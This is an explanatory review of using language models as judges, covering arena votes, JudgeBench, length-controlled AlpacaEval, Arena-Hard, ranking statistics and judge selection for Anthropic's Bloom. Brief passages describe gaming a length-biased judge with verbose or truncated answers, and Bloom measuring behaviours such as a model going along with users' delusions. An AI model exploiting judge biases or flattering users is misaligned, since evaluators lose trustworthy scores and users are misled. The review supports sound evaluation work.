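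Arena has a commercial interest in the comparison because it benefits if customers trust its reward model more than an LLM judge they could run themselves. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reported in June that Arena's paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue. In October, investors valued the company at $3.1 billion, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). Arena has promised to evaluate all publicly released models on its leaderboard by the same method regardless of commercial interest, but that promise doesn't cover how it compares its own product with the alternatives.

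### When presentation and correctness pull apart

*DSArena*, the November 2026 study of data-science agents, collected votes on much longer pieces of work. Users submitted their own datasets and questions, and two anonymous AI agents each produced a full analysis. The reports averaged 13 pages. Over four months, 779 users cast 2,038 votes on agents built on 12 models. LLM judges also decided 500 of these pairs. Claude Sonnet 5.5 agreed with the user on 67.2% of them, MiMo V2.6 Pro on 66.6% and GPT-5.6 Luna on 66.2%.

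With 500 pairs, each figure has a margin of error of about four points, so the differences between the judges are too small to rank them. Each pair also had only one human vote, so there is no rate of agreement between humans to compare the judges with.

Close competition can't fully explain why agreement was so much lower than in 2023. The agents differed a lot in strength, and the one built on Claude Opus 5 won 88.5% of its comparisons. The users' greater interest in presentation probably contributed too. They chose the report with more figures 69.7% of the time, compared with an average of 56.7% for the judges. Users also had a stronger preference than the judges for reports with more pages, though the two groups hardly differed in their preference for more words. The judges more often chose the analysis in which the agent had made more tool calls, meaning it had run more operations on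 the data.

In 37 of the 500 pairs, the judges agreed that one report had better figures and the other was more correct. Two of the judges picked the more correct report in 29 of these pairs, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 picked it in 25. Users picked it in only 15. In one pair about survival analysis, which estimates the time until an event such as death or relapse, the user chose the report with the stronger charts, but all three judges chose the other. Two of them explained that it properly handled cases whose outcome was still unknown and did not treat a non-significant difference as proof that two groups were the same.

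The judges decided which report was more correct, and no statistician checked the 37 pairs, so these votes don't prove the users wrong. Users also considered accuracy, citing "More accurate" in 48.5% of the comparisons where they gave reasons and "Better charts" in 31.8%. Some may have wanted the more accurate report but been unable to tell which one it was.

The disagreements also changed the leaderboard. The study ranked the 12 models by the users' votes and by each judge's votes on the same 500 pairs. Spearman's rho between the human ranking and a judge's ranking was 0.643 for Claude Sonnet 5.5, 0.538 for MiMo and 0.455 for GPT-5.6 Luna. Each model appeared in only about 83 pairs on average, so chance probably accounts for part of the mismatch.

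### Judging correctness instead of predicting votes

Testing whether a judge can recognise the right answer requires questions with known answers. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) built such a test, *JudgeBench*, because they doubted that crowd voters could check hard problems in the time available. They argue that a judge should first consider whether an answer follows the instructions, then whether it is correct, and only then its style. If someone asks for the capital of Spain, "Barcelona" is wrong but should beat "1+1=2", which is true but doesn't try to answer the question. When both answers follow the instructions, the correct one should win regardless of style.

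JudgeBench has 350 pairs of answers to difficult questions in general knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding. It sampled several GPT-4o answers to each question, kept only the questions GPT-4o sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong, and paired a correct answer with an incorrect one. One question gives the total power at the output of a noisy communication channel and asks for the channel's capacity. The correct answer is 0.5 bits. The incorrect answer uses the same formula and is explained just as confidently, but it treats the total power as the signal power and arrives at 0.79 bits.

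Because one model wrote both answers in each pair, the answers have a similar style, and a judge can't raise its score by favouring its own family of models. Arena has studied this bias in twelve LLM judges. The method makes the test harder for the model that wrote the answers. When Tan and colleagues built a second set of pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, that model's score as a judge fell from 64.3% to 44.8%, while GPT-4o's fell only from 56.6% to 53.9%. Judges seem to do especially badly on questions where they make mistakes themselves.

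Each judge sees every pair in both orders, and Tan and colleagues count contradictory verdicts as wrong. They describe GPT-4o's score of 56.6% as only slightly better than random guessing, which they put at 50%. That baseline fits a judge that picks an answer at random and keeps it when the order is swapped. A judge that guessed separately for each order would be right both times only 25% of the time, so GPT-4o's result was better than the comparison suggests. The best judge in the original study was OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons through a problem before answering and scored 80.9%.

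Current scores are much higher. In Subramanian's tests, published in November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 94.7% and GPT-5.6 scored 93.1% when they could reason before giving a verdict. Subramanian also cites another study in which GPT-6 scored 93.1%. These scores are slightly easier to achieve than the original ones, because Subramanian averaged each judge's probabilities over the two orders instead of counting contradictions as errors.

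Both studies also tested judges against the human votes from MT-Bench, which makes it possible to compare the two abilities directly.

| Judge | Agreement with MT-Bench votes | Accuracy on JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| *Tan and colleagues, contradictory verdicts count as wrong* | | |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 79.0% | 52.3% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 56.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 79.5% | 64.3% |
| *Subramanian, average of both orders* | | |
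| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 82.6% | 70.1% |
| pplx-decider 1.2 (decision model) | 86.3% | 81.1% |
| GPT-5.6 without reasoning | 83.1% | 84.4% |

In Tan and colleagues' results, the three judges are within half a point of each other on agreement with MT-Bench votes but up to 12 points apart on correctness. Haiku 5.5 and GPT-5.6 are also half a point apart on the votes but 14 points apart on correctness. An evaluator who compared these judges only on the votes would conclude that the choice hardly matters.

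The votes also provide little evidence that more capable judges agree more with people. GPT-5.6 without reasoning agreed with the MT-Bench voters 83.1% of the time, about the same as GPT-4 did three years earlier, though the 2023 figure excluded contradictory verdicts. Pplx-decider, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, agreed with the voters most often. Since two people agreed on only 81% or 82% of these comparisons, there may be little room for improvement. A preregistered 2026 study of five judges also found that cheaper models matched arena voters better than larger ones.

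More capable models are clearly better at judging correctness, and reasoning helps even more. It raised GPT-5.6's score on JudgeBench from 84.4% to 93.1%. Tan and colleagues found that a model's accuracy as a judge was usually close to its accuracy when it solved the same problems itself, with large exceptions in some subjects. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 88.1% of the coding problems but judged only 64.3% of the coding pairs correctly, whereas GPT-4o judged maths better than it solved it. The most capable model in a family is not always the best judge. In *RankJudge* (2026), a synthetic benchmark of judges on longer conversations, Claude Opus 4.7 was Anthropic's headline model at the time but placed below both Sonnet 4.6 and Gemma 4 31B, a much cheaper open-weight model.

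An evaluator can also get much of the benefit of a frontier model without using it as the judge. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 pairs of answers to ten maths questions, in both orders, and it accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 cases. When they had GPT-4 solve each question separately and then put its solution in the judge's prompt, the failures fell to 3. Subramanian split these steps between different models. GPT-5.6 wrote one short reference answer per question, and the decision models only had to check whether a response agreed with it. Eleven of the 14 decision models scored between 90.3% and 93.4% on JudgeBench, statistically indistinguishable from Opus 5.5 and from GPT-5.6 with reasoning.

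The saving grows with the number of answers per question, because the frontier model solves each question only once. On another test, where the judge picks the best of 16 answers, a GPT-5.6 reference and 16 calls to a decision model called Jev cost half a cent per question. Judging the answers directly cost about 8 cents with GPT-5.6 using reasoning and 13 cents with Opus 5.5. Using a reference only works for questions with a final answer, which most open-ended requests don't have.

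## Rankings of whole systems: does the judge reproduce the human order

Many evaluations only need to show which system is better overall. A judge can get this right even if it often disagrees with people about individual answers, because some errors cancel out over hundreds of comparisons. Errors that don't cancel out can misrank a system even when the judge agrees with people most of the time.

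### From verdicts to a leaderboard

The cheapest way to rank systems by pairwise comparison is to compare each one with the same fixed opponent, which evaluators call the baseline or anchor. A system's score is its win rate:

win rate = (wins + ½ × ties) / comparisons

A system with 280 wins, 40 ties and 180 losses has a win rate of 60% if a tie counts as half a win. Comparing every system with one fixed opponent takes much less judging than comparing every pair. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) compared every pair of 22 systems on 750 requests, which took 173,250 comparisons per judge. Comparing 21 of the systems with the remaining one takes 15,750.

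Win rates are misleading when systems face different opponents, as they do in an arena, because a system can get a high win rate by meeting weak ones. Arena leaderboards therefore use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each system i a strength s_i and assumes that

P(i beats j) = e^(s_i) / (e^(s_i) + e^(s_j))

The evaluator looks for the strengths that make the observed results most probable, which means maximising this sum over all comparisons:

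Σ [y log P(i beats j) + (1 − y) log(1 − P(i beats j))]

Here y is 1 if i won, 0 if it lost and 0.5 for a tie. Only differences in strength matter, and a lead of 1 corresponds to a 73% chance of winning. Leaderboards usually convert strengths to the Elo scale from chess by multiplying them by 400/ln 10 (about 174) and adding a constant. On that scale, a system with a 100-point lead should win 64% of the time.

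The Bradley–Terry model can rank two systems that were never compared directly, as long as a chain of shared opponents connects them. If every system is compared only with the same fixed opponent, the model ranks the systems in the same order as their win rates.

### Errors that average out and errors that don't

Suppose human voters compare each of three systems, X, Y and Z, with the same opponent, without ties, and two judges then decide the same comparisons. One judge is noisy and reverses 30% of the human verdicts at random. The other is biased towards Z and copies the human verdicts, except that it turns 40% of Z's losses into wins.

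| System | Win rate from human votes | Noisy judge | Biased judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 60% | 54% | 60% |
| Y | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Z | 40% | 46% | 64% |

The noisy judge agrees with people on only 70% of comparisons but still ranks the systems correctly, because its errors pull all the win rates towards 50% without changing their order. The biased judge agrees with people on 92% of comparisons but ranks the worst system first.

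More comparisons make the noisy judge's ranking more reliable. With 100 comparisons per system, chance could easily reverse X and Y, because the 4-point gap between them is smaller than its standard error of 7 points. With 10,000 comparisons, the standard error falls to 0.7 points. More comparisons don't correct the biased judge's ranking, which would still put Z first after a million.

As *JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2024) argues, tests of judges on single answers can't distinguish these cases, because they measure how many errors a judge makes but not how those errors are distributed across systems. An evaluator who wants a leaderboard has to compare the judge's ranking directly with a human ranking.

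### AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard

Two early automated benchmarks compared their rankings of systems with the human ranking from Chatbot Arena. One of them, AlpacaEval, has 805 instructions that represent what users typically ask. It compares each system's answers with those of a fixed opponent. According to AlpacaEval's *Leaderboard*, that opponent was OpenAI's Davinci003 in the original version and a preview of GPT-4 Turbo in version 2.0. GPT-4 Turbo also became the judge, and for each instruction it gives the probability that the new system's answer is better.

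Developers could exploit this judge's preference for long answers. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, told GPT-4 Turbo to answer with as much detail as possible, and its win rate against its own ordinary answers rose from 50% to 64.3%. When they told it to be concise, its win rate fell to 22.9%. They corrected for length by fitting a regression to the judge's preferences:

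P(system wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(system term + length term + instruction term))

The system term is the difference in quality between the system and the opponent, and the instruction term accounts for instructions that suit one of them better. The length term depends on how much longer the system's answer is, with a diminishing effect as the difference grows. Setting the length term to zero gives an estimate of how often the system would win if both answers were equally long.

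After the correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate varied only between 41.9% and 51.6% across the three prompts. Spearman's rho with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98 over 38 systems, though not quite statistically significantly (p = 0.07). The correction also created a new way to cheat. When Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers down to a few characters, its win rate was 3.7% without the correction and 25.9% with it. Limiting the size of the length term reduced the corrected rate to 12.2%.

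Arena-Hard followed in April 2024. LMSYS's *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) describes how the research group behind Chatbot Arena selected 500 difficult requests from 200,000 that users had sent to the site. GPT-4 Turbo judged each system's answers against those of GPT-4-0314, an early version of GPT-4. For each request, the judge first wrote its own answer and then chose one of five verdicts, from "A is much better" to "B is much better". It saw each pair in both orders, which made 1,000 verdicts per system at a cost of about $25.

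*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) reports in its abstract a 98.6% correlation with human rankings for Arena-Hard. Its comparison of 20 leading systems gives lower figures, with a Spearman's rho of 0.93 and a Kendall's tau of 0.80. A tau of 0.80 means the judge and the voters put 19 of the 190 possible pairs of systems in opposite orders.

Length-controlled AlpacaEval had a rho of 0.92 on the same 20 systems, compared with the 0.98 that Dubois and colleagues reported for 38. The correlation was probably higher for the longer list because it contained more weak systems, which are easy to rank. A correlation with the arena therefore provides little information about a judge unless the evaluator also reports which systems were ranked.

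Rank correlation also ignores how certain the ranking is. MT-Bench had a rho of 0.90 on these systems, but its 95% confidence intervals overlapped for 77% of the pairs, so it couldn't confidently rank most of them. Li and colleagues therefore also use a measure that scores each pair of systems. A benchmark gains a point if it and the arena both separate the pair confidently in the same order, loses a point if the orders differ, and gets nothing if either can't separate the pair confidently. The average over all pairs was 0.91 for Arena-Hard and 0.27 for MT-Bench.

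### What happened when the judge changed

When LMSYS tried Claude 3 Opus instead of GPT-4 Turbo as the judge for Arena-Hard, Spearman's rho with Chatbot Arena fell from 0.94 to 0.77. The win rate of Yi-34B, an open-weight model, rose from 23.1% to 46.6%, and Anthropic's models gained between 11 and 17 points. LMSYS found that Claude 3 Opus rarely rated one answer much better than another, even when it identified a serious error.

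This comparison justified choosing GPT-4 Turbo over Claude 3 Opus in April 2024, for these requests and these systems. It is also evidence against choosing a model as judge only because it is a frontier model, since LMSYS considered both models the strongest available.

Changing the judge doesn't always change the order. Dubois and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large rank the same five systems, and all three produced the same ranking. The win rates still differed considerably. For example, Mistral Large's win rate was 45.5% when it was the judge and 28.2% when Claude 3 Opus was. The five systems range from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 Turbo, which makes them easier to rank than the systems at the top of a leaderboard.

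*From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (Kargi and Salinas, 2026) reports that on the Arena-Hard leaderboard in May 2026, Gemini 2.5 had a win rate of 79.0% with one judge and 49.1% with another, which moved it from second place to eighth. The leaderboard's margins of error, 2 and 2.5 points, evidently did not account for the choice of judge.

### Forty-eight judge configurations

Gera and colleagues made a much broader comparison. They collected the answers of 63 systems to Arena-Hard's 500 requests and scored them with 48 judge configurations, producing 1.5 million scores. Eight configurations were reward models, and the other 40 combined ten LLMs with four prompts:

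- give the answer a score from 0 to 100
- choose one of five labels from "very bad" to "very good"
- say whether the answer is good, with the probability of "yes" as the score
- compare the answer with GPT-4-0314's answer

The researchers ranked the systems by each judge's scores and compared these rankings with Chatbot Arena's ranking for difficult English requests. Qwen2.5-72B was the best judge, with a tau of 0.83. GPT-4o reached 0.82, the same as a reward model with only 8 billion parameters. GPT-4o mini and the much larger Llama 3.1 405B both reached 0.81, and Llama 3.1 8B reached 0.78. A tau of 0.83 is equivalent to putting about 8.5% of the pairs of systems in the wrong order, and a tau of 0.78 to about 11%.

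These figures somewhat overstate agreement because each one comes from the model's best combination of prompt and aggregation method, which the researchers chose using the same human ranking. The arena voters also saw different requests from those the judges saw. But neither problem obviously favours small models, so the results are good evidence that, in 2024, an evaluator did not need the largest model to reproduce the arena's order.

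The choice of prompt mattered nearly as much as the choice of model. Asking judges for scores out of 100 or verbal labels generally gave better rankings than asking them to compare each system with GPT-4-0314, although GPT-4o did best with comparisons. The study used no other opponent, and comparisons might have given better rankings with a different one.

Gera and colleagues also measured how far each judge favoured particular systems. Their basic measure of bias subtracts the human win rate for a system from the judge's win rate against each opponent, then averages the differences. Many judges shared the same biases. Most overrated Athene-70B, often putting it first. GPT-4-0613 was 27th in the human ranking, but its median rank among the judges was 38th. Replacing one of these judges with another would often have led to the same mistake.

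Judges with larger biases tended to rank the systems less accurately (r = −0.56), but judges that exaggerated the differences between systems tended to rank them better (r = 0.55). When people preferred the stronger system in about 80% of battles, Llama 3.1 405B often picked it in more than 90%. This exaggeration makes the order easier to see, but it also means that a judge's 90% win rate isn't a reliable prediction of how often users will prefer the system.

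Kargi and Salinas found the same exaggeration in 2026 with eight open-weight judges. The judges' Elo ratings for 55 systems differed from the human ratings by 46 points on average. When the researchers replaced each win or loss with a probability based on the gap between the judge's scores for the two answers, the average error fell to 18 points and the order of the systems hardly changed.

### How the fixed opponent changes the ranking

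AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard both used a version of GPT-4 as the fixed opponent. In March 2026, Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested how much the choice of opponent matters. They used the 750 requests of Arena-Hard 2.0 and made each of 22 systems the opponent in turn. Five open-weight models judged the answers, and the researchers compared the resulting rankings with the arena's and with a ranking based on all pairs.

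The best opponents came from the middle of the ranking, and the strongest and weakest systems made the worst ones. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the worst opponent was OpenAI's o3, the strongest system. It beat all the other systems on about 500 of the 750 requests, and when two systems both lose to o3 on a request, the result doesn't show which of them is better.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues call a request informative for a pair of systems if the two get different verdicts against the opponent. On average, 45% of requests were informative with o3 as the opponent and 61% with o3-mini. To have an 80% chance of detecting that one system is better on 55% of informative requests, an evaluator needs 617 informative requests. That requires 1,372 requests in total with o3 as the opponent and 1,012 with o3-mini, both more than the benchmark's 750.

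Changing the opponent affected tau at least as much as changing the judge. When the judges compared all pairs, tau with the human ranking ranged from 0.33 for Qwen3 8B to 0.51 for GPT-OSS 120B, a difference of 0.18. With the judge held fixed, replacing the worst opponent with the best one raised tau by between 0.18 and 0.31. An evaluator who chooses a judge carefully but then uses the best-known system as the opponent could easily lose all the improvement from the better judge.

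A strong opponent distorts the ranking less when the systems differ widely. AlpacaEval 2.0 used the top system on its own leaderboard as the opponent, and its ranking still had a rho of 0.98 with the arena's. Its judge also gives probabilities instead of just picking a winner, so a system gets more credit for a narrow loss than for a heavy one.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend comparing all pairs if there are only two or three systems. For a longer leaderboard, they recommend running a trial on a small sample first and using an opponent from the middle of the range. Ten requests were enough to identify the least informative opponents. The evaluator also has to replace the opponent as systems improve, because a mid-ranked system eventually becomes a weak one.

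### A preregistered test on arena votes

Many evaluators accept low agreement on single answers because they expect the ranking to be right anyway. Han and Kim (2026) tested this expectation in November 2026 in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*. They preregistered their hypotheses, sample, prompt and analysis before collecting the judges' verdicts. They predicted that the median judge would have a kappa below 0.6 with the human votes but a tau above 0.8 with the human ranking.

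The votes came from a public release of Chatbot Arena battles from April to July 2025. Han and Kim kept only the battles that had a single request and a winner picked by the user. Their final sample had 4,000 battles between nine systems, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Claude Opus 4. The battles covered 33 of the 36 possible pairs of systems.

Five models judged every battle in both orders. Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite are low-cost models from three providers, while Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 are larger models from Anthropic. If a judge picked different systems in the two orders, or called either comparison a tie, the battle counted as a tie. Han and Kim calculated Bradley–Terry rankings from the votes and from each judge's verdicts.

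| Judge | Kappa with votes | Tau with human ranking | Pairs of systems in the wrong order (of 36) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 15 |
| Majority of all five | 0.27 | 0.78 | 4 |

The median kappa was 0.22, as low as predicted, but the median tau was only 0.67. Two judges produced nearly the human order despite low agreement on single battles, as expected. The expectation failed badly for GPT-6 Luna, since a random ranking would get 18 pairs wrong on average. The results were similar for English and non-English battles.

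#### Checking one judge with another

Evaluators without human labels sometimes repeat a comparison with a judge from another provider and trust the result if both judges agree. Han and Kim tested this with the three low-cost judges on the 23 pairs of systems for which the human votes showed a statistically significant winner. Precision is the share of a judge's significant conclusions that match those from the human votes. Coverage is the share of the 23 pairs for which the judge reaches a significant conclusion.

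| Source of the conclusion | Matches the human conclusion | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 22 of 23 | 96% | 100% |
| Flash-Lite | 22 of 23 | 96% | 100% |
| Luna | 7 of 14 | 50% | 61% |
| Haiku 4.5 and Flash-Lite agree | 22 of 23 | 96% | 100% |
| Haiku 4.5 and Luna agree | 7 of 8 | 88% | 35% |
| Flash-Lite and Luna agree | 7 of 8 | 88% | 35% |

On average, requiring agreement between judges raised precision from 80% to 90%, as the researchers had predicted, but the whole gain came from removing Luna's mistakes. Pairing Haiku with Flash-Lite did not raise precision because each had only one wrong conclusion, and it was the same one. An evaluator who used Haiku and checked it with Luna would have lost 15 of 23 conclusions and ended up with slightly lower precision.

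Without human votes, the evaluator also couldn't have known which situation they were in, because agreement between Haiku and Flash-Lite looks the same as agreement between Haiku and Luna. Frequent disagreement between two judges is a sign that at least one of them often disagrees with voters, but it doesn't identify which one.

The three judges also tended to disagree with voters on the same battles. Among battles where every judge picked a winner, all three disagreed with the voter in 15.8%, compared with the 3.5% expected if their disagreements were independent. A bias shared by the judges could explain this, but so could voters choosing an answer that most people would consider worse. With only one vote per battle, Han and Kim couldn't tell these explanations apart.

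#### How many verdicts a judge needs

Han and Kim also drew repeated samples of 25, 50 and 100 battles from each pair of systems. They recorded the smallest sample size at which at least 95% of samples favoured the same system as the full set of votes. The analysis covers the 23 pairs in which the human win rate was at least 10 points from 50%.

Haiku and Flash-Lite needed only 25 verdicts to settle on the human winner in 22 of these pairs, and never settled on it in the remaining one. With human votes, eight pairs took 50 or more. The two judges' verdicts were therefore less noisy than individual votes, probably because a judge's preferences stay much the same from battle to battle, while the votes come from many different people.

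The other judges often failed to reach the human conclusion at any sample size (on 6 pairs for Sonnet, 8 for Opus and 16 for Luna). On these pairs, the judge's overall win rate favoured the wrong system or was too close to 50%. More verdicts don't correct a judge that favours the wrong system, as in the example with X, Y and Z. Han and Kim suggest using a small set of human labels to find a judge that fits the task, which would address the cause. Judging for the whole study cost about $157, so testing several candidates is affordable when human votes already exist.

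#### How far the results reach

With nine systems, a few swaps change tau considerably. The gap between 0.89 and 0.67 comes from four pairs. Han and Kim also simulated judges that made the same number of errors at random, and every real judge's tau fell within the simulated range. The rankings alone therefore can't show that the judges' errors were systematic. Better evidence of systematic error is that each judge consistently rated some providers' systems higher or lower than voters did. For example, the votes put Claude Opus 4 seventh, while Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 put it fourth.

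Both larger judges came from Anthropic, so the study's comparison between large and small judges doesn't show how the larger OpenAI or Google models would have done. Luna ran with reasoning turned off, whereas Opus and Sonnet used a little reasoning, and this difference may have caused some of Luna's poor results. The gain from checking one judge with another depends entirely on Luna. Han and Kim also dropped a sixth judge, an open-weight model, after seeing the Anthropic judges' results. They gave the practical reason that they didn't open another hosting account, but dropping the judge still departed from the preregistered plan.

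In June 2026, Kargi and Salinas reported rankings much closer to the human one, using the same release of arena votes. Their seven open-weight judges had kappas between 0.06 and 0.21, but the judges' rankings had a Spearman's rho between 0.75 and 0.94 with the human ranking. The contrast is partly due to the choice of statistic, because rho is usually higher than tau. In Han and Kim's study, rho was 0.97 for Haiku and Flash-Lite and 0.78 for Opus and Sonnet. Only Luna, at 0.22, fell below Kargi and Salinas's range.

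Luna's result still shows that kappa is a poor guide to how well a judge ranks systems. In Kargi and Salinas's tests, GPT-OSS-20B had a kappa of 0.06, almost the same as Luna's, but a rho of 0.90. Kargi and Salinas ranked 52 systems, which probably differed more in strength than Han and Kim's nine. They also kept battles that users had called ties, which lowers agreement on single battles without necessarily affecting the order. Judges seem to reproduce the broad order of a long leaderboard quite reliably, but an evaluator ranking a few close competitors needs to test the judge on systems like those.

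### Closer taste or better judgment

Haiku 4.5 and Flash-Lite may have done better than Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 because their preferences are closer to those of arena users. Han and Kim suggest that larger models may give more weight to correctness and less to presentation than casual voters do, and the DSArena study found such a difference. If this explains the result, the larger judges scored lower because they noticed errors that users overlooked.

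The cheaper models may also have been better judges of these battles. Many arena requests, such as a request for a birthday message, have no correct answer, and the user's preference is the best available evidence of which response is better. For these requests, the better judge is the one whose choices are closer to the user's. A larger model that picks a more careful or complete answer than the user wanted would be making a mistake.

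For questions with a correct answer, the cheaper models are less likely to be better judges, since more capable models did much better on JudgeBench. But a judge that often misses errors in single answers can still rank systems by accuracy. In *Correct Looks Better*, Remeli and Hardt had five LLM judges compare answers to questions from five benchmarks with known answers, then calculated Bradley–Terry rankings of 10 to 27 systems. Kendall's tau between these rankings and the ranking by accuracy was above 0.79 on all the benchmarks taken together.

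Pairwise comparison was especially useful for weak judges. On SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, a weak judge's ranking was 38.2% away from the correct one when it marked each answer as right or wrong, but only 20% away when it compared answers. In about 60% of the pairs, both answers were right or both were wrong, so the judge had to rely on superficial features. Even these pairs contained useful information about which system was more accurate (tau of 0.68), apparently because better systems also write answers that look better.

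A cheap judge could therefore match the arena's order partly by identifying which systems are more accurate, without being able to explain what is wrong with a particular answer. Remeli and Hardt's results don't show whether Haiku and Flash-Lite did this, because the study used other judges and questions with known answers.

Han and Kim do not endorse either explanation. They write that the cheaper judges' preferences were closer to those of arena voters, but that this does not show their verdicts were more correct. Experts could help settle the question by labelling the battles on which Haiku and Flash-Lite disagreed with Opus and Sonnet. If the experts mostly sided with the larger models on factual and technical requests, the cheaper judges' lead there would reflect the voters' taste. If they sided with the cheaper models, the case for a frontier model as the default judge would be weaker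 even for evaluators who care only about correctness.

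## Scores on scales and rubrics: selecting a judge from several candidates

To score answers on a scale or against a rubric, many evaluators test several models against a sample of human labels and use the best one from then on. This test is better evidence than a model's general reputation. But the sample is often too small to show which candidate is best, and a judge that ranks first on one task can rank last on another.

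### The usual procedure

1. Draw a sample of the answers that the judge will have to score, or of similar ones.
2. Have people score the sample, ideally with more than one person per answer.
3. Run every candidate judge on the same answers.
4. Compare each candidate's scores with the human scores, using a statistic such as kappa, F1 or a rank correlation.
5. Use the candidate with the best result for all later scores.

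Anthropic followed these steps for Bloom, a tool that measures how often an AI system shows a particular behaviour, such as going along with a user's delusions. A researcher describes the behaviour, then Bloom generates scenarios that might provoke it and runs them on the system. A judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10, and a transcript that scores at least 7 counts as showing the behaviour.

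Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, refined the judge's instructions by reading transcripts and looking for mistakes. After finalising the instructions, they hand-labelled 40 transcripts covering 12 behaviours and had 11 models score them. The table shows Spearman's rho between the human scores and those of six of the models, as reported in Anthropic's announcement of the tool.

| Judge | Correlation with human scores |
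|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.86 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.75 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5 | 0.47 |
| o4-mini | 0.27 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.23 |

Opus 4.1 became the judge for Bloom's published results on 16 models. Since a rank correlation doesn't show whether one rater is consistently harsher or more generous, Gupta and colleagues also checked whether Opus and the human scored transcripts in the same range. The two agreed most consistently on low scores (1 to 3) and high scores (7 to 10), which matters most for a tool with a cut-off at 7. The researchers found no systematic error in the few cases where one gave a low score and the other a high one.

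The judges also scored the same 50 transcripts five times. The Claude models hardly ever changed their scores, while GPT-5's varied considerably. This inconsistency may explain part of GPT-5's low correlation. If so, averaging several of its scores for each transcript would raise the correlation.

### What 40 transcripts can show

Anthropic did not publish margins of error for these correlations, but a standard approximation gives a rough idea of them. It converts a correlation r into

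z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

With n items, the 95% interval for z is z ± 1.96 / √(n − 3), and converting both ends back gives the interval for r. This gives 0.75 to 0.92 for Opus 4.1 and 0.57 to 0.86 for Sonnet 4.5. Both intervals are slightly too narrow because the approximation suits Pearson's r better than rank correlations.

The judges may differ in quality even though their intervals overlap. Both scored the same 40 transcripts, so a sample with many clear-cut cases would make both correlations too high. This shared sampling error widens each interval but has little effect on the difference between the correlations. A paired test accounts for this, but it requires a measure of how closely the two judges agree with each other.

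Anthropic reports a correlation of 0.85 between the scores of Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5. A test that wrongly treats the two results as independent gives a p-value of 0.18. The Meng–Rosenthal–Rubin test, which is paired, gives about 0.03, or about 0.05 with a more cautious allowance for rank correlations. Opus 4.1 was therefore probably the better judge of such transcripts, but the size of its lead is very uncertain. The 40 transcripts covered 12 behaviours, an average of three or four each, which is far too few to show that Opus was better at judging any one behaviour.

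The winner's score is also likely to be too high. Suppose all 11 judges had a true correlation of 0.75. On a sample of 40, some would score higher by chance, and the evaluator would pick the highest. That judge's measured correlation would average about 0.84 if the judges' sampling errors were independent, and about 0.81 if they were as closely related as those of Opus and Sonnet. Bloom's candidates differed far more than chance would explain, so Opus 4.1 had fewer serious competitors and its 0.86 is probably less inflated than in this example.

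Reporting the winner's score on a second labelled sample removes the inflation, because that sample wasn't used to pick the winner. Running the winner again on the original sample doesn't help, because any advantage it had on those transcripts by chance would remain. With only 40 labels, splitting them in half would make the choice of judge much less reliable, so it is better to label more transcripts.

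Gupta and colleagues note that Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 probably did best partly because the team had refined the prompts in response to Claude models' mistakes. New labels can't correct this advantage. It isn't a problem for someone using Bloom with these prompts, since the test measured the combination they will use, but it weakens the evidence that Claude models are better judges in general. A fairer comparison would give every candidate the same amount of prompt refinement.

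### A larger sample and a smaller gap

Yu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *GUESSARENA*, used a sample 30 times as large. In their guessing-game benchmark, the tested model asks questions to identify one of 30 cards, each with a technical term such as "pharmacologist". The judge is given the card and replies "Yes", "No", "Invalid" or "End". GPT-4o was the default judge, and the researchers checked it afterwards by having people label 1,200 instances and comparing GPT-4o with five other models.

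| Judge | Agreement with human labels | Instances judged differently from GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.33% | |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 88.33% | 142 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 88.25% | 153 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 88.00% | 174 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.42% | 177 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 86.08% | 159 |
| Majority vote without GPT-4o | 90.58% | 143 |

The last column allows a rough paired test. GPT-4o matched the human label 1,108 times and Qwen2.5-72B 1,060 times, a lead of 48. The two judges gave different answers on 142 instances, and only these can favour one judge over the other. If the judges were equally good, the lead would have a standard error of at most √142, or about 12. The actual lead is four times that, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. GPT-4o's lead over the majority vote is only 21, or about 1.8 standard errors by the same calculation, so it is unclear whether GPT-4o was really better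 than the other five models together.

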